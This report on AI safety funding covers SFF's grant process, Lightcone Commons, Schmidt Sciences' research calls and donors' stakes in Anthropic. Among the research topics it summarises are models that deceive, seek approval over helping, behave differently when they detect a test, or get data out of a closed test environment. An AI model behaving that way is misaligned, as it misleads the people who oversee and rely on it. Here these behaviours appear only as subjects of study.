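| The software was full of bugs and regularly deleted edits. | The edit log showed one note that had reverted to an older version and three that had lost text. SFC would return the missing text. |
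| Recommenders had no good way to divide the work. | They could mark their interest in a proposal and claim it for closer study. |
| The form is exceptionally long, and applicants need a second one for the speculation grant. | Both requests are on one form, and the question about urgency is optional. A shorter form would attract more careless applications. |
| Decisions take five months from the deadline. | Speculation grants exist to provide money sooner, and speculators approved more than $8 million in April and May. |
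| SFC does not seem to interview its users. | It does, but more interviews would be valuable. |

SFC's reply corrects some details, and its point about the speculation grants is good, since a small group with an advance may be able to wait until autumn for the rest. But an advance does little for a project that needs a full year's funding before it can hire anyone. The reply on workload is weaker, because SFC had increased the number of proposals to skim by two-thirds and left the rest of the work the same.

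The critic's most serious complaints concern the curves, and SFC's reply does not address them. The software turns the curves into grants automatically, so a recommender who misunderstands them can misdirect a lot of money. One experienced recommender had entered curves that assigned no value to money beyond $1.7 million for any applicant, and changed some of them after the critic objected. Seven of the final recommendations were for more than $1.7 million, so a limit like that could easily have affected the result. A recommender who thought the example might be about them said the figure had made more sense in context, but still endorsed the whole criticism.

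The critic expected the matching pledges to cause more errors of this kind. SFC explained the details only at the end, and several recommenders had probably left the settings at their defaults. Because pledges made up about a quarter of Tallinn's 2026 recommendations, wrong settings could matter a lot.

The critic also says that recommenders, when drawing their curves, pay too little attention to an applicant's runway, which is how long it can operate on the money it already has, and tend to overlook what Good Ventures would do. If Good Ventures was going to cover a group's whole budget, a grant from Tallinn mainly saves Good Ventures money. A professional grantmaker who has followed the group for years would probably know this, but most recommenders are new, and nobody at SFF is responsible for following an applicant from one year to the next.

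The special tracks have kept more of their recommenders than the Main Track has. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) names six recommenders. The three from the Freedom and Fairness Tracks, Nell Watson, Zvi Mowshowitz and Irene Solaiman, served again in 2025, but none of the three named from the Main Track was among the named recommenders that year.

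The recommenders' limited time also restricts how much they can learn. Twelve recommenders working the promised 30 hours each would have spent 360 hours on a round worth $63.64 million, or about one hour for every $177,000. A new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, who might direct $30 million a year in about 1,800 working hours, would have about one hour for every $17,000. Even if the recommenders worked 100 hours each, they would have only about a third as much time per dollar as the grantmaker. The critic thinks they read few applications in full and often used AI summaries instead.

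Still, the critic called the grants "moderately good" and guessed that they achieve over half of what a better system could with the same budget. The critic also thinks SFF does much more good than harm and keeps the funders in control. These are one person's guesses, made before the funders had decided the 2026 grants. The complaints about software and training are easier to address than the one about unfamiliar recommenders, because SFF regularly changes recommenders to get new perspectives. SFC promised to collect feedback and interview recommenders as the round ended.

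### What Lightcone Commons changes

Lightcone Infrastructure helped develop the S-Process algorithms and software, and is now trying to fix many of these problems with its own platform, Lightcone Commons. The platform's first round of grants has been decided. Applicants submit only a short case for funding, which they can update at any time. Evaluators can also recommend an organisation that has not applied, and the platform imports applications from places such as Manifund.

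Donors to Lightcone Commons do not have to commit money in advance. They can read all the applications and almost all the evaluations, see where their money would go if they followed a particular evaluator, and leave if they dislike the result. This makes it easier for a cautious donor to try the platform. But the amount available may change until the end, so the platform may be no more predictable for applicants than SFF.

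Evaluators get 2% of the money that donors let them direct, and the platform gets 3%. Donors pay both fees, which would total $2.25 million on the $45 million Lightcone forecast for its first round. An evaluator who directs $5 million earns $100,000, enough to justify months of work, so recommendations could get the time they lack at SFF. But the 2% also gives evaluators a reason to tell donors what they want to hear, and an evaluator who advises a donor to wait a year earns nothing from that advice. Lightcone lets donors see the records of evaluators' debates, which may help them notice flattery.

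Lightcone argues that charitable donors all want to give last, because others may then pay for the popular projects. When two donors on its platform want to fund the same project, they also split the cost in proportion to their total giving in that round.

If A and B in the earlier example were donors with $300,000 each, they would split the first $200,000 for X under this rule. A would then have $200,000 left for Y and perhaps further funding for X, and B would have $200,000 left for Z. Z would receive $100,000 less than under turn-taking, and A would not have to hide an interest in X to get B to contribute.

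The difference could be large for real grants too. Tallinn supplied 54% of the money in SFF's 2026 Main Round. If both he and Moskovitz had wanted to fund the whole $315,000 for Apollo, Lightcone's rule would have charged Tallinn about $170,000 instead of $9,000. Lightcone admits that the rule is imperfect. A donor can still avoid paying by pretending not to want a project, but has less reason to do so because donors who support a shared project each pay only part of its price.

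Lightcone Commons is clearly more flexible and pays evaluators better, while SFF has years of published grants that a donor can examine. A donor who needs a decision in a few weeks would do better with a faster grantmaker than with either.

### A prize for inspecting rivals

SFC is also trying prizes. It offers $5 million to $20 million for starting "Independently Supervised Peer-Assisted" inspections between frontier companies, in which one company would help examine another under an outside supervisor. The inspections would cover security dangers before a model's release, such as a leak from the company or a model getting data out of its closed test environment.

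Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, has promised at least $5 million. He will add one dollar for every two that other funders give, up to another $5 million, so the prize can reach $20 million only if others give $10 million.

An ordinary grant can pay an evaluator but cannot make a company give that evaluator access. A prize cannot force access either, and $20 million is little incentive for a frontier company, especially if the inspectors come from a competitor and might learn its secrets. The prize is more likely to help by paying someone to work out inspection rules that protect those secrets. Companies that already want inspections could then adopt the rules.

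## Running an open call for university research, as Schmidt Sciences does

Schmidt Sciences publishes research questions and invites scientists, mostly at universities, to propose ways of answering them, whereas the Survival and Flourishing Fund lets applicants propose whatever work they like. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* argues that academics could do much more of the basic safety science that companies have little commercial reason to fund.

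### Writing the questions

Schmidt Sciences' first AI safety programme covered the testing and evaluation of language models. In March 2025, a month after announcing that programme's awards, Schmidt Sciences opened a call on inference-time compute, the computing power a model uses to work out an answer. Models that use a lot of it write out a chain of reasoning before they reply. This makes them better at hard problems, but may also cause new kinds of failure.

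Applicants to Schmidt Sciences' *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm* (2025) had to name the biggest technical safety problem or opportunity created by models that use inference-time compute, and explain how they would tackle it. One suggested topic was whether a model's written reasoning shows how it really reached its answer. If it doesn't, someone checking the reasoning for signs of bad intentions could miss them. Schmidt Sciences excluded policy research, as well as general alignment theory with no connection to inference-time compute.

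The 2026 call is much broader. *Schmidt Sciences' request for proposals on the Science of Trustworthy AI* sets out three aims, each with a long list of questions.

The first aim is to explain and predict misalignment, in which a model learns a goal its developers did not intend. For example, if people reward answers that users like, a model may learn to seek approval instead of to help. The two goals produce the same behaviour until a user wants to hear something false. One question on the agenda is whether researchers can detect this kind of substitute goal inside a model and design training that prevents it.

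The second aim is to develop tests and remedies that still work outside the conditions in which researchers created them. Here Schmidt Sciences asks when models behave differently because they detect a test, and how a test can still be informative if they do.

The third aim covers systems that are more capable than the people checking them, and groups of AI systems that interact. One question is when a weaker supervisor can successfully train a stronger system. Researchers have proposed several methods, such as having two models debate while the supervisor judges their arguments. Schmidt Sciences wants experiments on these methods because most earlier work on them was theoretical.

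The agenda leaves some room for sceptics. It uses "goal" to mean whatever a model reliably steers toward, and includes the question of when the idea helps to predict behaviour at all. A scientist who thinks language models have no real goals could propose an experiment to show it. But applicants also need a plausible argument that their work will reduce risks from frontier AI, which is harder to make for someone who thinks people exaggerate those risks.

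### Deception and groups of agents

Schmidt Sciences ran two narrower calls in 2026. The first was on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. *New RFP on Interpretability from Schmidt Sciences* asks for ways to detect and correct deceptive behaviour, which it defines as a contradiction between what a model says or does and what it internally represents as true or best.

To succeed, a new tool has to beat methods that do not use the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. This requirement is sensible because examining a model's internal activity takes extra work, which gains nothing if reading the model's answers exposes as many lies. Schmidt Sciences also welcomes negative results that show where ordinary training works better than methods based on interpretability. It calls the programme a pilot and may invest much more if the pilot makes progress.

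The same programme includes a competition between red teams and blue teams. According to Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability*, the blue teams must find deceptive behaviour without knowing in advance what it is. A researcher who knows which lie to look for can build a detector that catches only that lie, so a blinded contest is a much better guide to how a tool would perform in practice.

The other call was on the safety of many AI agents acting together. Schmidt Sciences manages it for a group of funders that also includes Google DeepMind, Google.org, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the British government's research agency ARIA. The call offers up to $10 million in total, according to Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026). Suggested topics include simulated marketplaces for testing agents and ways to monitor large numbers of agents after release.

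Reviewers for this call also consider "philanthropic fit". Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* explains that applicants should identify a market failure or similar reason why companies are unlikely to solve the problem. Other donors could copy this criterion, because it makes applicants explain why the work needs charitable funding. The criterion is a little awkward here because Google helps fund the call, and the founders of the charity running it got their wealth largely from Google shares.

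### What the first projects study

Many of the 27 projects in the first programme deal with basic problems of measurement. Two concern contamination, which happens when a test's questions appear in a model's training data and inflate its score. Another aims to formalise defences against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI system will read.

These problems matter to people who disagree about extreme risk. People who think AI companies exaggerate their products' abilities want to know whether a model has memorised a test's answers, and so do people who rely on the test to warn of a dangerous ability. Arvind Narayanan and Yoshua Bengio could therefore both take part in the programme without agreeing about how dangerous AI is.

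One project is called "Five Nines of Reliability for AI Agents", after an engineering term for a system that works 99.999% of the time, or fails once in 100,000 tasks. This is difficult to test, because an agent would have to complete about 300,000 tasks in a row without a failure for a research team to be 95% confident that it was this reliable. If an agent fails with probability p on each task, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.00001, this chance falls to 5% when n reaches about 300,000.

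Manifund counted 21 further projects from the call on inference-time compute. Some universities have described theirs:

- Aylin Caliskan at the University of Washington received $300,000 to study when and why language models reason toward a conclusion they already favour, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026).
- Vasilis Syrgkanis at Stanford and Andrew Ilyas at Carnegie Mellon want models to explain their reasoning more truthfully, according to Stanford MS&E's *Vasilis Syrgkanis receives Schmidt Sciences Science of Trustworthy AI award*.
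- Atlas Wang at the University of Texas is working on models that leave sensitive information out of an answer but may still reveal it in their written reasoning. UT Austin ECE's *Wang Receives Science of Trustworthy AI Grant* describes methods for removing it from both.

The programme has begun to produce published research. Schmidt Sciences lists work from it at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in December 2025, ten months after the first awards. Publication there means that other specialists reviewed the work, but it doesn't show whether the calls changed what scientists study.

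Schmidt Sciences also funds some safety research through AI2050, a fellowship programme for individual scientists. Schmidt Sciences (2025) named 28 fellows who could receive more than $18 million over three years, or about $640,000 each. ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, describes several projects from the 2026 group, which also has 28 fellows. Francis Bach, at the French research institute Inria, plans an external check on whether the evidence supports an AI system's actions. Sahar Abdelnabi, in Tübingen, is studying how to stop AI agents from trusting each other too much. Not all of AI2050 is safety funding, since Bernhard Schölkopf is building models that can help with scientific discovery.

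### How much to offer

The first programme's $10 million came to about $370,000 per project. The later calls had these terms:

| Call | Deadline | Size of grant | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference-time compute | 30 April 2025 | Up to $500,000 | 12–18 months |
| Trustworthy AI, Tier 1 | 17 May 2026 | Up to $1m | 1–3 years |
| Trustworthy AI, Tier 2 | 17 May 2026 | $1m to $5m or more | 1–3 years |
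| Interpretability | 26 May 2026 | $300,000 to $1m | 1–3 years |
| Multi-agent safety, Tier 1 | 8 August 2026 | Up to $300,000 | 1–2 years |
| Multi-agent safety, Tier 2 | 8 August 2026 | $300,000 to $1m | 1–2 years |

Grants can be much smaller than the maximum. *Event Recap* (2026), from TDAI, an institute at Ohio State University, mentions one Schmidt grant of $500,000 to three researchers and another of $92,364 for work on safety at inference time.

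Schmidt Sciences limits overhead to 10% of the grant, which leaves $450,000 of a $500,000 grant for the research itself. If a postdoctoral researcher costs $120,000 a year and a doctoral student $90,000, that pays for one postdoc and two students for 18 months, with nothing left for computing. The limit directs more of the money to research, but American universities usually charge much higher overhead rates on government grants, so they may have to cover some of a project's costs themselves.

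A Tier 2 grant could also pay for engineers and large experiments. Schmidt Sciences is most interested in this tier and gives priority to projects that are clearly the lead scientist's main focus. That should discourage well-known professors from taking on a $5 million grant alongside many other commitments.

Larger grants also leave money for fewer projects. The $20 million that Manifund expects for 2026 would pay for four projects at $5 million each, or 54 at the 2025 average. A donor who funds universities partly to get a wide range of views should limit how much goes to the largest projects.

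Schmidt Sciences usually pays for a large project one year at a time, and later payments depend on progress. It can therefore stop funding a weak project early. But some universities may not advertise a three-year post until they have the money for all three years, so Schmidt Sciences will pay for such posts in advance.

### Judging the proposals

Schmidt Sciences' staff and outside reviewers judge each proposal on its scientific quality, likely impact, team and cost. They use the same criteria for both tiers of the Trustworthy AI call but hold Tier 2 proposals to a higher standard.

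Schmidt Sciences also told applicants why proposals commonly fail. Some have no central question or describe their methods vaguely. Others propose a new test without a good argument that its results will mean anything, or do not explain what anyone would learn if the project failed.

A team that wants to build a test for deception should show that the test measures deception and not confusion, and that models which do well on it also deceive people less in ordinary use. It should also consider whether the test will still work after developers start training their models to pass it. Few of the many teams that could write a set of trick questions for a chatbot could address all three issues.

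For its call on inference-time compute, Schmidt Sciences first asked applicants for a statement of at most 500 words, then requested full proposals only from those it selected. This saves a lot of effort, but reviewers may find it hard to judge an unfamiliar idea from so little text. In its multi-agent call, Schmidt Sciences does not accept letters of support, which should help scientists without prominent contacts.

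### Supplying computing power, models and engineers

University scientists need computing power and access to models, as well as money, to study advanced AI. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety supplied computing power to the first programme, and OpenAI supplied access to its models. In 2026, applicants for the Trustworthy AI call could ask for money to buy computing power or for time on Schmidt Sciences' own machines. They could also get credits for several companies' models and help from professional software engineers.

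Credits let researchers send a model questions and read its answers, which is enough for many kinds of tests. Interpretability researchers also need the weights, which frontier companies generally keep private for their best models, so these researchers usually have to work on models with public weights and hope the results carry over.

### Late awards

Schmidt Sciences had promised decisions on the Trustworthy AI and interpretability calls by summer 2026, and on the multi-agent call by autumn. As of 1 November, it had not announced awards from any of these calls, according to Manifund. By then, applicants to the Trustworthy AI call had waited five and a half months since the deadline.

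Michael Belinsky, who led the programme, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July, just as decisions on the first two calls were due. By November, Schmidt Sciences' website still did not list a successor. Manifund estimates that only about two of the charity's staff work on AI safety, so his departure may well have caused some of the delay, although Schmidt Sciences has given no public reason. The charity had still chosen its AI2050 fellows for 2026 by 19 October, when ELLIS congratulated them.

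Schmidt Sciences published no award date or total for its earlier inference-time call. News of those grants came from universities in March and April 2026, about a year after the call opened. Schmidt Sciences may have told successful applicants privately, and some of them could have started work well before the news came out. But other donors need to know what a call has funded so they can support good proposals that were turned down and avoid paying for the same work twice.

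Before advertising a decision date, a donor running a similar call should have at least two people who can finish it. The donor should tell applicants if decisions will be late, because a scientist waiting for a grant may turn down other money or lose a student to another project.

### Two funds that mix company and other money

The Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), is a larger programme of the same kind. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60, about 7.5% of the original applicants. If a full proposal takes 40 hours to write, the shortlist saved the other applicants about 28,000 hours.

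The fund had £27 million in all, so the 60 grants average at most £450,000, and less if the institute kept some of the money for its planned second round. The projects show how many disciplines an open call can reach:

- Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are studying how rules and incentives could make AI systems safer, and what such systems should remember or forget.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method that should make it easier to predict what a model will learn.
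- LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, is building an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Schmidt Sciences' first programme included a project on a similar idea.

AI companies provide a significant share of the money. Manifund's bulletin says no backer's contribution is public, but the institute reports £5.6 million from OpenAI, about 21% of the total. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also contributed, so the companies' combined share is higher. A government institute selects the grantees, which gives them some protection from the companies, but less than if the companies had paid nothing.

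The AI Safety Fund has closer ties to AI companies. Its supporters include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Schmidt Sciences, Jaan Tallinn and two other philanthropic foundations. The nonprofit Meridian Institute managed the fund until 2025. When Meridian announced that it was closing, the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry group, took over, so researchers who want a grant from the fund for work that criticises one of those companies now have to apply to its industry group.

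The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 grants totalling more than $5 million, chosen from over 100 proposals. Only four recipients are universities. The others include Apollo Research, FAR.AI and SecureBio. This made the fund useful to nonprofits and small companies that could not have led a project in the multi-agent call or preferred a different source of money. The fund now appears to be winding down.

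### What university grants do well and badly

Universities are good at training researchers. Grantees in earlier Schmidt programmes have used the money to pay graduate students and postdocs, who learn to do safety research while working on the project. But the grants are often shorter than a doctorate, so a student may need other funding to finish.

University grants also bring in people who would probably never apply to an AI safety nonprofit. The economists in the Alignment Project can keep their posts and their other research while they work on AI, so they do not have to find a new job if the project fails. They are also less likely than AI safety specialists to share the field's usual assumptions.

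Peer review is a more limited advantage. It can catch errors and makes it easier for strangers to trust a result, but nonprofits and companies can submit papers to the same conferences. Reviewers also rarely repeat a large experiment, so publication does not prove the result is right.

Slowness is a clear weakness of this approach. In its inference-time call, Schmidt Sciences asked for "swiftly conducted" research, but applicants had to write two proposals before starting projects of a year or more. Schmidt Sciences may also need up to 90 days to check that a foreign institution qualifies for charitable money. By the time a team publishes, AI companies may have replaced the models it studied. A safety score for one particular model quickly loses its value, though findings about how models learn can remain useful.

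Another weakness is that university researchers have limited access to frontier companies. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first outside groups to examine its safety work from inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. None of them is a university. OpenAI did not necessarily turn universities away, and full-time evaluators may suit the job better. But academics whose only access is through credits for a company's models cannot study its internal monitoring or unreleased systems.

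The difference can influence where people choose to work. In July, Nichols (2026) reported in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* that Tsimerman was joining OpenAI because he thought an AI company was the best place to work on safety. But he is also setting up his own institute with money from Coefficient Giving, so he does not see the companies as the only place for such work.

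Universities also struggle to keep software engineers, who can earn far more in industry and get little credit for academic papers. Schmidt Sciences addresses this by offering engineering help. Shared engineers can make a research group's code faster and more reliable, but a project that needs several engineers every day for two years will have to hire its own. Hiring them is one of the better uses for a Tier 2 grant.

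## Checking donors who own shares in AI companies

Several of the largest donors to AI safety research own shares in the companies that researchers are supposed to check. These donors may favour research that suits the companies, perhaps without noticing. Careful reviewers can keep weak projects out of a funding call, but they have no say over where the donor's money comes from. A donor whose wealth depends on AI share prices will also have least to give after a crash, however fairly the donor chooses grants.

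### Jaan Tallinn's stake in Anthropic

Dario Amodei approached Tallinn in early 2021 while looking for investors in his new company, Anthropic, according to Forbes Kazakhstan's *How Anthropic Made One of Its First Investors a Billionaire* (2026). Tallinn led the company's first large funding round, which International Business Times puts at $124 million. Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026, and press reports afterwards valued Tallinn's stake at about $18 billion. That is more than 500 times the $34.1 million he provided for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) 2026 Main Round.

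Just over two weeks after Anthropic's listing, Tallinn called for a halt to the training of new AI models. If governments did what he asks, he would most likely lose billions of dollars, even though a halt might protect Anthropic from new competitors, since he would let people keep using existing models. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.1 trillion the day after it listed (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*). They are probably counting on better models, which a halt would stop the company from making.

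Tallinn has defended his AI investments by arguing that his money displaces money from people who care less about safety, and that an investor can raise concerns with the company's leaders. Critics reply that he helped start another competitor in a race he thinks could kill everyone.

The critics have the stronger argument. If other investors would have provided the $124 million anyway, Tallinn's money made little difference to Anthropic, although the profits now belong to someone who gives to safety research. If not, he helped launch a frontier company that might otherwise have stayed small. It is also hard for outsiders to see how much influence he has. Anthropic's seven co-founders control 50.1% of the shareholder votes, so he cannot overrule them.

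There is little sign, however, that Tallinn uses his grants to protect Anthropic. Manifund lists speed limits for AI, liability laws, off-switches and certification of data centres among his priorities, and all of these could cost the company money. The SFF round he funded with Moskovitz also recommended a grant to PauseAI Global, which campaigns for a halt. His shareholding could still affect which projects people propose, since a group planning to investigate Anthropic may decide not to ask one of its shareholders for money.

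Tallinn also invests in companies that sell safety tools. *London startup Sequent raises $2.2M to mathematically prove code safe* (Dina, 2026) reports that his firm Metaplanet co-led the round for Sequent, whose software searches for mathematical proofs that code obeys its safety rules. This investment is far smaller than his Anthropic stake, but the conflict can be more direct, because a grant for research on such proofs could make Sequent more valuable. SFF's recommenders should know about investments like this before they judge applications in the same field.

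### Moskovitz and Schmidt

Dustin Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic. Bass (2026), a critic of the company writing on X, says Moskovitz put the shares into the foundation Good Ventures. Bass says the shares were worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later, and that they make up most of the foundation's portfolio.

Moskovitz cannot spend Good Ventures' money on himself, because American law requires a private foundation to use its assets for charity. But if Anthropic doubled in value, the foundation would have billions more for the causes he and Tuna care about.

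Bass concludes that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll", which is literally false because METR refuses money from AI companies. Bass's broader claim is that METR cannot risk disrupting Anthropic's growth because its funders depend on that growth. This is also doubtful, since a fund of $7.7 billion could pay for a group of METR's size for many decades even if the shares rose no further.

METR published its disagreement with Anthropic two weeks before the company listed, when bad news could have been especially costly. The timing is some evidence of METR's independence, but that evidence is weaker because METR's main finding, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, may have pleased investors.

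Critics also disagree about the direction of any bias. Bass thinks Anthropic's wealth funds alarming claims because they make the company's models seem powerful and may lead to rules that suit it. Some people who want to stop AI development fear instead that money from Anthropic will go to technical research that lets companies carry on, while campaigns against the companies get too little. An alarming or reassuring result is not enough to show that a donor's shares influenced it.

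Eric Schmidt personally invested in Anthropic in 2021. Ehsan (2026), in *Google's Former CEO Quietly Owns 1% of Anthropic*, puts his stake at about 1%, which would have been worth about $11 billion the day after the listing. Google, the source of much of his fortune, is also one of Anthropic's biggest shareholders. If he still holds much Google stock, he also has an indirect stake in Anthropic through Google.

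Schmidt Sciences uses outside reviewers, which makes it harder for Eric Schmidt's investments to influence who wins a grant, but they could more easily influence which research questions the charity asks. For example, its 2025 call on inference-time compute excluded policy research. That kept out proposals for rules that could cost Google or Anthropic money, though the charity may only have wanted to keep a science programme focused. A donor in this position could ask people who own no AI shares to write the questions for the next call.

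### The OpenAI Foundation

Almost all of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, which was about 26% after the company restructured in October 2025. At OpenAI's early 2026 valuation of $850 billion, the stake would be worth about $220 billion. That is more than 100 times what Manifund expects all thirteen grantmakers in its table combined to give to AI safety in 2026. The foundation also has power over OpenAI because it appoints the company's directors.

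Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the foundation's AI resilience programme. Much of the programme's work raises no serious conflict of interest, since a grant for detecting new diseases has little bearing on OpenAI's reputation, but a grant to test OpenAI's models does raise one. The foundation is hiring a programme officer for model safety, who may have to decide whether to fund a researcher whose results could embarrass OpenAI.

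Outsiders cannot yet tell how the foundation handles such cases, because it had still not published its AI resilience grants in November. According to Manifund, it also offered no way to apply for AI safety funding. Publishing the grants would at least show whether any recipients criticise OpenAI. A stronger remedy would be to let an outside grantmaker decide how to spend the model-safety budget.

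### What Anthropic's founders and staff have promised

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged 80% of their shares in the company to charity. The day after the listing, their combined holdings were worth about $142 billion, so the pledges were worth about $114 billion. Each founder had sold about 3.38 million shares in the offering, or roughly 1.4% of what they held, so nearly all of this wealth was still in Anthropic shares.

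Anthropic's filing for its listing describes the founders' pledges as voluntary and revocable, with uncertain timing and recipients, according to Sataua (2026) in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. A founder could therefore give late, give less than promised or give nothing.

Even a founder who honours the pledge in full may keep power over Anthropic. The founders exercise their 50.1% of the votes through a jointly owned company, and each can give away up to 98% of the shares they had at the listing and still help decide how those votes are cast. A separate trust limits this power because it can appoint most of the board, but an evaluator that accepted a founder's money would still be examining a company its donor helps to run.

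Other employees have pledged shares, and Anthropic has promised to match some of these gifts. A pledge is generally hard to enforce until the employee transfers the shares. Once the shares are in a donor-advised fund, they belong to the charity that runs it, and the employee cannot take them back. But the fund may hold the money for years before any researcher receives it.

Much of the money may go to other causes. Fortune (2026) describes a campaign against factory farming that raised $2.3 million and whose organisers began holding dinners at AI companies. Anthropic also has a Public Benefit Fund, with shares worth about $50 billion at the last private price. According to Sataua, the fund could support nonprofits or give money directly to particular groups of people, and it may help workers affected by AI.

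Anthropic appears to recognise that shares can affect its employees' judgement. It asks job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero, according to *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026). This is a weak test, because a candidate can give a noble answer without giving anything up.

### The projection of $40 billion a year

In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, told Smith that the new wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. He compared this to four or five Gates Foundations, but noted that it is less than a tenth of what Americans already give.

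Berger used a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated that the two listings would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If donors spent 10% of that each year, they would give $37 billion a year. The projection therefore requires both companies to list, and so far only Anthropic has. It also requires the shares to hold their value, the owners to keep their promises, and the money to go out quickly.

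The 10% spending rate may be the weakest assumption. American private foundations have to spend only about 5% of their assets a year, and donor-advised funds have no legal minimum. The consultancy Geneva Global predicts in *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* that the new donors will end up closer to the minimum than the maximum. At 5%, Ransohoff's $370 billion would produce $18.5 billion a year, or $3.7 billion if the assets lost 80% of their value.

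The projection also covers every cause, and Berger did not say how much would go to AI safety. Even 5% of $40 billion would be $2 billion a year, more than Manifund expects from all thirteen grantmakers in 2026.

Some charities are already acting on these expectations. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that nonprofits are preparing to grow. According to Reid's (2026) *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Coefficient and Good Ventures have promised an extra $3.5 billion for global health in those two years, partly because they expect giving from Good Ventures and other funders to rise. Spending early can save lives and prepare projects that later donors could support, but it leaves less in reserve if those donors do not appear.

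### A safety budget after an 80% fall

Anthropic's share price fell from about $97 to $85 on its second day of trading. That cut the value of the founders' pledges by about $16 billion, more than eight times the field's expected giving for 2026. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that its funding depends on the value of the companies it scrutinizes.

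Suppose AI shares fall by 80%, other assets keep their value, and each donor keeps giving the same fraction of their wealth. If *s* is the fraction of a donor's wealth held in AI shares before the fall, their giving drops to (1 − 0.8*s*) times its old level. A donor with half their wealth in AI shares would give 60% as much as before.

The table applies this to Manifund's figures for 2026. The OpenAI Foundation's share must be close to 100%, and the others are assumptions.

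| Grantmaker | Expected 2026 giving | Assumed share of wealth in AI companies | Giving after the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1,000m | 50% | $600m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250m | 100% | $50m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200m | 50% | $120m |
| Ten others | $402m | 50% | $241m |
| **Total** | **$1,852m** | | **$1,011m** |

The total falls by 45%. If the 50% figures were 25% instead, about $1.33 billion would be left, and if they were 80%, about $630 million. All these totals are higher than the $566 million for 2025, so the field would probably survive. But organisations that had hired people based on their 2026 grants would have to lay many of them off.

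A later crash could be more disruptive. Suppose Anthropic's founders and staff were by then giving AI safety $3 billion a year, all from their shares, and other giving had stayed at its 2026 level. The crash would cut total giving by 67%, from $4.85 billion to $1.61 billion. The field would still have more money than it would have had without Anthropic's donors, but far more people would lose their jobs.

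Donors could limit the fall in funding by giving away a larger fraction of what remained. Tallinn's stake would still be worth about $3.6 billion, roughly 100 times what he provided for SFF's 2026 Main Round. The OpenAI Foundation would still have about $44 billion. How much these two spent on safety after a crash would depend more on their willingness to give than on their wealth.

Good Ventures could less easily absorb a loss. By Bass's figures, its Anthropic shares would lose about $6.2 billion, equal to three years of Coefficient's giving to all causes at the 2026 rate. AI safety would then have to compete for money with the promises to global health. Tuna told Stanford PACS that she and Moskovitz were already approaching a "spend-down rate", a pace that would use up their fortune instead of preserving it. Moskovitz has other assets, but any shares he still holds in Meta, Facebook's parent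 company, might fall too, because Meta also trains advanced AI.

Donors may still have a reasonable case for holding AI shares, a strategy investors call mission hedging. The shares will probably rise if AI advances quickly, which is also when safety research becomes more urgent. If progress stalls, the shares may crash, but there will be less danger to study. The argument fails when share prices and danger move in opposite directions. A price war could wipe out the companies' profits while their models kept improving, or a serious accident could crash the shares while making safety research more urgent.

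### Testing the safeguards

On 22 October 2026 Coefficient announced that, by default, neither it nor Good Ventures would keep a stake in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. They will donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets. The aim is to keep their AI policy grants independent of any company's profits. According to Manifund, Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

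This policy removes the most obvious motive for bias, because the profits go to someone else. However, Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) describes a commitment of future equity, so the policy appears to leave out the Anthropic shares that Bass says Good Ventures already holds, which are worth far more.

Coefficient has supported AMF for 15 years, so it also has some interest in how much money AMF receives. Good Ventures' promises for 2027 and 2028 include $2 billion for malaria work. If the donated shares rose sharply, Good Ventures could later give less to AMF and spend the savings elsewhere. This gives Coefficient a much weaker interest in the share price than owning the shares would. In a crash, the policy would do little for safety budgets, and AMF would bear the loss on the donated shares.

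The Astralis Foundation has a stricter rule, which bars gifts from major AI companies and their employees, and from governments and political parties active in AI policy. A researcher with an Astralis grant can criticise Anthropic without wondering whether an Anthropic employee paid for the work. But Manifund's description of the rule does not mention outside investors, so someone with holdings like Tallinn's or Schmidt's might still be allowed to give.

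Astralis can afford to refuse employees' money while it has enough other donors, but if every grantmaker adopted the same rule, the field would turn away much of the new money it expects. The rule also offers only partial protection against a crash. Although Astralis does not depend on any one donor, its donors may still own AI shares, if only through ordinary investment funds.

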